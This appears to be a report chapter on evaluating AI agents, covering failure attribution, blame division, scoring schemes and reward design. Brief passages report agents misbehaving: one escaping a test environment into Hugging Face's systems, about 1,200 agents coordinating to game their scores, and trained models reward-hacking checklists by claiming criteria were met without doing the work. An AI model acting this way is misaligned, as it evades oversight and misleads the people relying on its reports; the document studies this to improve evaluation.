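Experts disagree about causes even when they have plenty of time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked every step that contributed to a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), by contrast, at least two of three annotators agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of customer-service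 failures and 91.9% of coding failures. It is easier for two people to agree on the main error than for three to agree on every contributing step, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

Judges trace failures more accurately when they have more information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, gave them complete records of 220 failures, including what each agent received and wrote. The judges named the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting a judge rerun the system raised its accuracy in naming the step only to 33.3%.

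Newer models have improved on the early Who&When results, though long trials remain difficult. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.516 out of 1 for GPT-5.5 on 126 of the Who&When failures. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 longer failures for *LongRCA Bench*, in which the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. Their best method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 24.1% of these failures and the responsible role in 51.1%.

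Much higher scores exist, but they can be misleading. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each created by replaying the start of a successful trial and then injecting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers kept only errors that turned a success into a failure, so the cause is known. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the injected errors were easy to recognise. A simple classifier that read the reasoning at each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the systems.

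In one of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on its labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error. On a different benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors, 66% to 48%, but on mistakes the agents had made themselves, it scored 20% and GPT-4.1 scored 55%. High accuracy on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can explain ordinary failures.

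Few datasets record whether the agent was at fault at all. Raj and colleagues built one, MegaRCA-Mix, from 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens. People labelled each failure with a type of fault that attributes it to the model, harness, environment or grader. After one reading, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed faults and false alarms. The researchers then told it three times to look for evidence it had not yet examined, and its score rose to 0.608. On the first reading, it identified 5% of the failures caused by defects in the benchmark. After one further search, it identified 50%, without any false alarms.

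Results for coding tasks are more encouraging. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had people separate agents' failures from defects in the task. The annotators' agreement was 0.929, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A judge that could run code and tests reached 0.833 against the human labels. Weaker judges attributed failures to the task too often and made up plausible defences of the agent.

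For now, a good judge is more reliable at separating agent faults from task faults than at naming the exact step at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also found attributions more reliable in aggregate than for single cases. This helps a developer who wants to know which agent fails most often, but a large sample doesn't correct a judge's consistent tendency to excuse the agent.

### Dividing the blame for the stale price

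Even a perfect judge could not determine how much of the lost sale to blame on the tool and how much on the agent. With both faults, the success rate is 0.1 instead of 0.9, a loss of 0.8. Repairing only the tool raises the rate to 0.9, a gain of 0.8, while repairing only the agent raises it to 0.8, a gain of 0.7. The gains add up to 1.5, more than the 0.8 lost, because either repair alone prevents most of the failures.

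Measuring each fault alone greatly underestimates the loss they cause together. A stale price causes a loss of 0.1 if the agent checks it, and a missing check causes no loss if the price is current. The other 0.7 of the loss occurs only when both faults are present.

The Shapley value is a standard rule in game theory for dividing such a loss. It adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the extra loss each one causes.

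| Order in which the faults are added | Loss from the tool | Loss from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stale price, then missing check | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Missing check, then stale price | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The shares now add up to 0.8, but only because the rule gives both orders equal weight and so splits the joint loss of 0.7 equally. Someone could reasonably prefer one order. In this trial, the tool returned the wrong price before the agent failed to check it, and that order would put most of the loss on the agent. But if the developer had released the agent months before the tool broke, without a price check, the whole loss might seem to belong to the tool.

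The convention is equivalent to assuming that the agent checks prices exactly half the time, which few real agents will do. Under that assumption, the agent's chance of success would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 when the stale price arrived, and from 0.45 to 0.1 when it sent the quote unchecked. Those drops are the Shapley values.

The shares also depend on how the evaluator counts faults. Suppose the price goes stale only if an update fails and an alarm also fails to report it. Counting these as two faults instead of one raises the tool's combined share from 0.45 to about 0.57 and lowers the agent's to 0.23, although the trial is the same.

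The calculation also takes a lot of computation when there are many faults. Ten faults can occur in 1,024 combinations, each of which needs repeated replays. Shah therefore estimates the values from a random sample of orderings of the faults. In an artificial test where two steps caused a failure only together, the steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples.

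A repair team should usually ignore these shares and look at the recoveries. If adding a price check takes an afternoon and repairing the tool takes a month, the team should add the check first and expect to recover 0.7, twice the agent's Shapley value. Repairing the tool afterwards would add only another 0.1. The check may also catch errors in other tools, which these replays don't measure. Shapley values are more useful if the tool's supplier and the agent's developer have agreed to share the cost of the failure, because their payments have to add up to the total.

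Rating the agent's performance in Campbell's sense doesn't require dividing the loss, because skipping an easy check is poor work even when the price happens to be right. The rating still depends on what the agent could have known. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two trials can have the same tool fault and outcome even though only one agent saw evidence that contradicted the false information.

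### When one agent is another's environment

In a group of agents, the stale price might come from another agent, whose message is then part of the sales agent's environment. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues consider it inappropriate to blame either agent alone.

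The evaluator can replay this trial as with the price tool, either correcting the instruction and leaving the browsing agent unchanged, or keeping the bad instruction and making the browsing agent report that the control is missing. If each change on its own makes the trial succeed, the two agents share responsibility for the failure, as the tool and the sales agent did.

Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame when one is supposed to check another's work. Suppose a researcher agent invents a fact and a verifier agent misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the invention, because it came first and correcting it would have led to success. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. A judge could therefore give the same answer on both benchmarks and be wrong on one. An evaluator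 that rates each agent's own work would give both a low rating.

Sometimes no single agent is much to blame. A survey, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), cites an analysis of more than 1,600 transcripts, which found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. If nobody assigned the job of verifying facts, the system has to change, and searching for the agent at fault may only delay that change.

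An agent's own earlier actions can become part of its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, an experiment in which coding agents repaired a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers restored the software to a correct state after each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work. Someone who scored each repair separately might wrongly attribute much of this difference to harder bugs.

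### When nobody can replay the trial

An agent can't replay a conversation with a live customer, and a company can't always reverse a payment or withdraw a published file. Shah's method excludes real tools with such side effects. Exact replay may also be impossible if another company hosts the model, because the same input can produce different outputs.

An investigator can still prove from a price log that the tool returned an old price, and from the transcript that the agent did not check it, but cannot prove from either that a check would have saved the sale. Some records are also very large. Raj and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what happened, and on repeated readings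 they found evidence they had missed earlier.

An evaluator can also replay a decision without carrying it out. With the email system disconnected, the evaluator can give the sales agent the saved conversation up to the quote and have it choose its next action 50 times. If it skips the price check 45 times, the error is systematic and the developer should fix it. If it skips the check twice, the original mistake was probably a rare slip. The test doesn't need a customer, so it can't show how one would have responded.

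To learn that, the company can require a price check in a random half of future live conversations and compare the results. The choice has to be random because an agent that decides for itself when to check may do so mainly when a customer seems doubtful.

Suppose that among conversations with a stale price, 80% succeed with a check and 10% succeed without one. A check would then turn between 70% and 80% of all these conversations from failures into successes. Since 90% fail without a check, that is between 78% and 89% of the failures. If the original customer was typical, this is also the chance that a check would have saved the original sale. Data from more conversations would make the 80% and 10% more precise but could not narrow the final range to a single figure, because nobody can observe the same conversation both with and without a check.

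## Combining the scores in one report

By the end of an evaluation, the evaluator should have judged, for every trial, whether the agent's actions were sound and whether the result was good. The safest way to report these judgments together is to count the trials with each combination. Suppose two sales agents complete 100 trials each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions, good result | 60 | 45 |
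| Sound actions, bad result | 20 | 5 |
| Unsound actions, good result | 5 | 35 |
| Unsound actions, bad result | 15 | 15 |

The third row contains the corrupt successes. Which agent looks better depends on how somebody adds up the rows.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A after a tool repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 65 | 80 | 85 |
| Sound actions | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Both in the same trial | 60 | 45 | 80 |
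| Average of the first two measures | 72.5 | 65 | 82.5 |

A scores higher than B on everything except results. The last column shows A's scores if all 20 of its sound failures came from one faulty tool and repairing that tool turned them into successes. A's action score stays at 80 because the agent behaves the same way. Its other scores rise by 10 to 20 points, and someone who saw only those might think the developer had improved the agent. If the repair also turned B's five sound failures into successes, both agents would get good results in 85 trials, but A would still act soundly far more often.

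Publishing only the totals for results and actions would leave out how many trials had both sound actions and a good result. If an agent acted soundly in 80 of 100 trials and got good results in 65, the number with both could be anything from 45 to 65.

The full table also shows that A got a good result in 75% of its sound trials and B in 90%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in thirty. Perhaps the faulty tool affected A more often, or the soundness checks omit something B does better, such as writing persuasive messages.

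Real agents produce both kinds of mixed trial. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding trials that passed their tests and classified 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent had, for example, retried blindly or never verified its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, and ranking the models by the quality of their work instead of their pass rate moved some of them by as many as five places. *ClawTrack* (2026) also describes the opposite case, in which an agent pursued its goal well early on but failed after delivering an answer it had not verified. The correlation between process quality and success was 0.466, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

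The counts depend on where the evaluator draws the line between sound and unsound. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found correct and incorrect steps in both successful and failed trials, so if one wrong step made a trial unsound, a lot of good work would be marked unsound. Sahoo and colleagues call a pass lucky if it scores below 47 out of 100, and the score depends partly on how closely the trial follows the paths of other successful trials, so a wasteful but harmless trial could count as lucky. A company may prefer to measure waste separately and reserve "unsound" for faults such as broken rules and false statements.

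### Gates and weighted sums

Employers face a similar choice when they combine several assessments of a job applicant. In compensatory selection, they add up the scores, so a high score on one assessment can make up for a low score on another. With multiple hurdles, an applicant must pass each assessment to reach the next. Paul Spector's *Equations or Hurdles in Selection* warns that adding up scores could lead an employer to hire someone who is excellent at one critical skill and very poor at another. Adding up scores also assumes that more is always better, although a bank teller who needs basic arithmetic gains nothing from a doctorate in mathematics.

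The average in the second table is compensatory. It gives half a point to a sound failure and half a point to a corrupt success, as if they were equally good. If actions have weight *w* and results have weight 1 − *w*, the scores are

A = 65 + 15w

B = 80 − 30w

A leads whenever *w* is more than one third. Anyone who chooses the weight after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner.

A gate, like a hurdle, gives a point only if the actions and the result were both good. It needs no weights, but it gives the same zero to a sound failure, a corrupt success and a complete failure. Of A's 40 zeros, 20 would be fixed by a tool repair, while 35 of B's 55 zeros are corrupt successes.

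In research on hiring, adding scores together tends to work better than requiring a minimum on each. Ock and Oswald (2018), in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, simulated both methods and found that adding scores, known as compensatory selection, generally chose better workers and was worth more to the employer in most conditions. With a minimum, a small measurement error near the cut-off can cause a rejection, whereas errors in several scores partly cancel in a sum.

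Hurdles are often cheaper. personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a guide to software for comparing hiring methods, describes an employer choosing 100 people from 500 applicants. Giving every applicant all four assessments costs $500,000. Giving everyone the three cheap assessments and interviewing only the top quarter costs $162,500, and the expected performance of the people hired falls only from 0.59 to 0.57 standard deviations above the average applicant's.

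An evaluator of agents can save money the same way by sending only successful trials to a model judge. For agent A, the judge would read 65 transcripts instead of 100, and the gated score would still be 60. But the evaluator would not learn that 20 of the other 35 trials were sound, and so could no longer report an action score.

The case for adding scores together is also weaker for agents than for applicants. A poor interview is only evidence that an applicant might do the job badly, and other evidence can outweigh it. If the sales agent has lied to a customer about the price, it has already done the job badly, and a polite closing message does not make up for the lie.

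*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small language model that researchers trained with a weighted sum of checklist items. In medicine, its coverage of the checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on separate criteria that doctors wrote, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to earn easy points by giving advice nobody requested. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

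Grouping the same items, and giving a group points only if every item in it held, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method, which also cancelled a group's points for certain serious failures such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. A language model assigned these scores using the doctors' criteria; the doctors did not score the responses themselves. Two judges without a checklist overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's creative and other writing, so the harm was not universal. Gates seem most useful when one requirement matters much more than the others, as in an emergency.

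### When one violation should disqualify

A gate prevents compensation only within a trial. If agent A deleted the customer database in one of its 20 unsound trials, it would still score 60, because averaging across trials allows the 60 good ones to make up for the deletion. An evaluator who considers some actions unacceptable even once needs a second rule that disqualifies the agent, not just the trial.

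The alternative is to grade violations by severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate a safety score as

safety = 1 − (share of trials with a violation) × (average severity of those trials)

An unsound trial counts 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its worst violation. Suppose all of B's unsound trials involve minor violations (0.25) and all of A's involve serious ones (1). B scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 and A scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so B gets the higher safety score even though its share of unsound trials is more than twice A's.

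That conclusion may well be right, but the scale can hide catastrophic failures. An agent that forgets a confirmation message in 4% of trials scores 0.99, and so does one that destroys data in 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic, a difference that an average conceals. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. They also measure the frequency of violations separately from their severity.

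A violation should disqualify the trial if no result could make the action acceptable, as when the sales agent invents a discount to win an order. It should disqualify the agent if the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Graded scores suit minor violations that are easy to correct. They also suit rules that the judge often misapplies, because under a strict gate each of the judge's mistakes would result in a zero.

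eCampusOntario's *A Practical Approach to Setting Cut-off Scores* advises employers to write down the reasons for a cut-off while they are still fresh. For agents, the evaluator should do this before seeing any scores, wherever they set the limit.

### Cost in a separate column

Campbell's third quantity, productivity, divides effectiveness by cost. Suppose agent A costs $2 per trial and agent B costs $1. A costs $3.08 per good result and B costs $1.25, so B looks much cheaper. But if the company must later spend $10 fixing each corrupt success, A's cost rises to $3.85 per good result and B's to $5.63.

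Adding cost to a weighted sum would let an agent make up for false promises by using less computing. A ratio based on cost can also mislead when reported alone, because it improves when a supplier cuts its prices, even though the agent has not changed. The report should therefore list how much computing, time and human review each agent used, as well as their cost.

### Which rows matter to whom

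A buyer might start with the good results, where B leads by 15, and then estimate how much harm B's corrupt successes would do. If the unsound actions were clumsy but harmless, B may still be the better choice. If they were false promises to customers, the buyer may later face 35 complaints.

The developer of agent A should look first at the 20 sound failures. If the price tool caused them, rewriting the agent's instructions would probably help little, and the developer should ask the supplier to repair the tool. Agent B had only five sound failures, so its developer should concentrate on the 50 unsound trials, whatever their results.

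A safety reviewer should read B's 35 corrupt successes first. A failed trial usually attracts attention anyway, but a corrupt success may not, because the customer seems satisfied and the database is correct. Bad results are therefore less important to this reviewer than they look. Besides the rates, the reviewer needs to know what the agent did in the worst trial.

### What the report has to disclose

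Nobody can interpret the four counts without knowing how the evaluator produced them. A report should state at least:

- which unit the evaluator scored, including the versions of the model and harness
- what memory, time, tools and reasoning settings the agent had
- how many tasks there were, and how many trials of each
- what counted as sound, and how often the graders were wrong in each direction
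- which trials the evaluator left out, and why

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* similarly advises reporting an incident rate with a versioned description of how it was measured, rather than treating the rate as a property of the model alone.

How strongly a lead supports one agent over the other depends on the number of trials. With 100 independent trials per agent, the 95% confidence interval for B's 15-point lead on results runs from about 3 to 27 points. If the 100 trials were ten attempts at each of ten tasks, they would be weaker evidence of how the agents would do on new tasks. A report of no serious violations also needs the number of trials, since 100 trials can easily miss rare violations.

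A judge's errors can affect two agents' scores differently. Suppose the judge misses 20% of unsound trials and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Its count of 20 unsound trials for A would be correct, because the misses and false alarms cancel. Its count of 50 for B should be 60, which would make B's action score 40. A reader could not make this correction from a single accuracy figure for the judge.

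Excluding trials can also change both scores. If the evaluator excludes A's 20 sound failures because the tool was broken, A's success rate rises from 65% to 81%, but its rate of sound actions falls from 80% to 75% because all the excluded actions were sound. The exclusion may be fair, but readers need the counts from before and after it.

Sahoo and colleagues publish most of what a reader needs for this. Of their 2,614 trials on 60 tasks, 1,389 passed, 1,217 failed and 8 had no recorded outcome. They kept only the 47 tasks with at least five passing trials, because their method compares each trial with other passing ones. This left 1,815 trials. The pass rate was about 53% in the full set and 63% in the smaller one. Without the counts, a reader couldn't work out that this rule explains at most 52 of the 253 passing trials missing from the smaller set, since each of the 13 excluded tasks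 had at most four.

Seven people labelled steps as exploring, implementing, verifying or organising the work, with a reported agreement of 0.933. That is strong evidence for the labels, but it doesn't show that people would agree about which passes were lucky.

### When the score becomes a target

Campbell calls measurement "a very powerful treatment" because it defines goals and guides action. This can go wrong, Kerr (1995) explains in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, because people and animals find out which activities bring rewards and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often neglecting everything else. Something similar can happen with an AI agent that doesn't know about a leaderboard, because developers may train a model on the score or keep whichever version scores highest.

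Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the argument a mathematical form. A simplified version has a worker who divides attention between two tasks, in amounts t₁ and t₂, and who minds only the total. If the employer pays α₁ and α₂ per unit of attention on top of a fixed wage β, the worker's payoff is

β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the work. If α₁ is larger than α₂, moving a unit of attention from the second task to the first raises the worker's pay and costs nothing extra, so the worker abandons the second task. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ has to be zero, and any reward for the first has this effect.

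Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of one task. More generally, the reward for one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure. Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared this would lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

The sales agent's first task might be to close sales, and its second to be honest about the product. Training it on sales alone encourages any shortcut that increases sales. According to Barres and colleagues, about 1,200 AI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate an attempt to game their scores, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

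Rewarding results can also teach bad habits without deliberate cheating. Sahoo and colleagues point out that training sets of coding trials commonly keep every trial that passed its tests. A model trained to imitate these trials therefore learns from lucky passes as well as careful work. This is evidence about the training data, and the effect on the trained agent's habits is still an inference.

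Rewarding visible procedure has the opposite weakness. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions, using a judge that marked the answers against a checklist. One model learned to write that its answer met the criteria without supplying the required content. A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When they told the judge to give no credit for claims alone, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model with different initial training lost almost nothing, so the problem is avoidable. These were written answers, but a sales agent could learn in the same way to write "I have checked the price" without opening the price list.

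A better judge helps only if the checklist is complete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with a medical checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The training used a strong judge, but the checklist left out important ways an answer can be bad.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that rewarding one thing while hoping for another can be reasonable, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A developer might reasonably reward sales and protect honesty by other means. A fixed wage wouldn't work, because a model learns nothing from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that constraints can replace rewards when work is hard to measure. For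 example, the company could set the harness to block a quote until the agent has opened the current price list.

Developers can also keep some checks out of training and use them only for evaluation. In the medical experiment, the checklist score alone would have shown an improvement. The researchers could see the damage because they had kept the doctors' criteria out of training.
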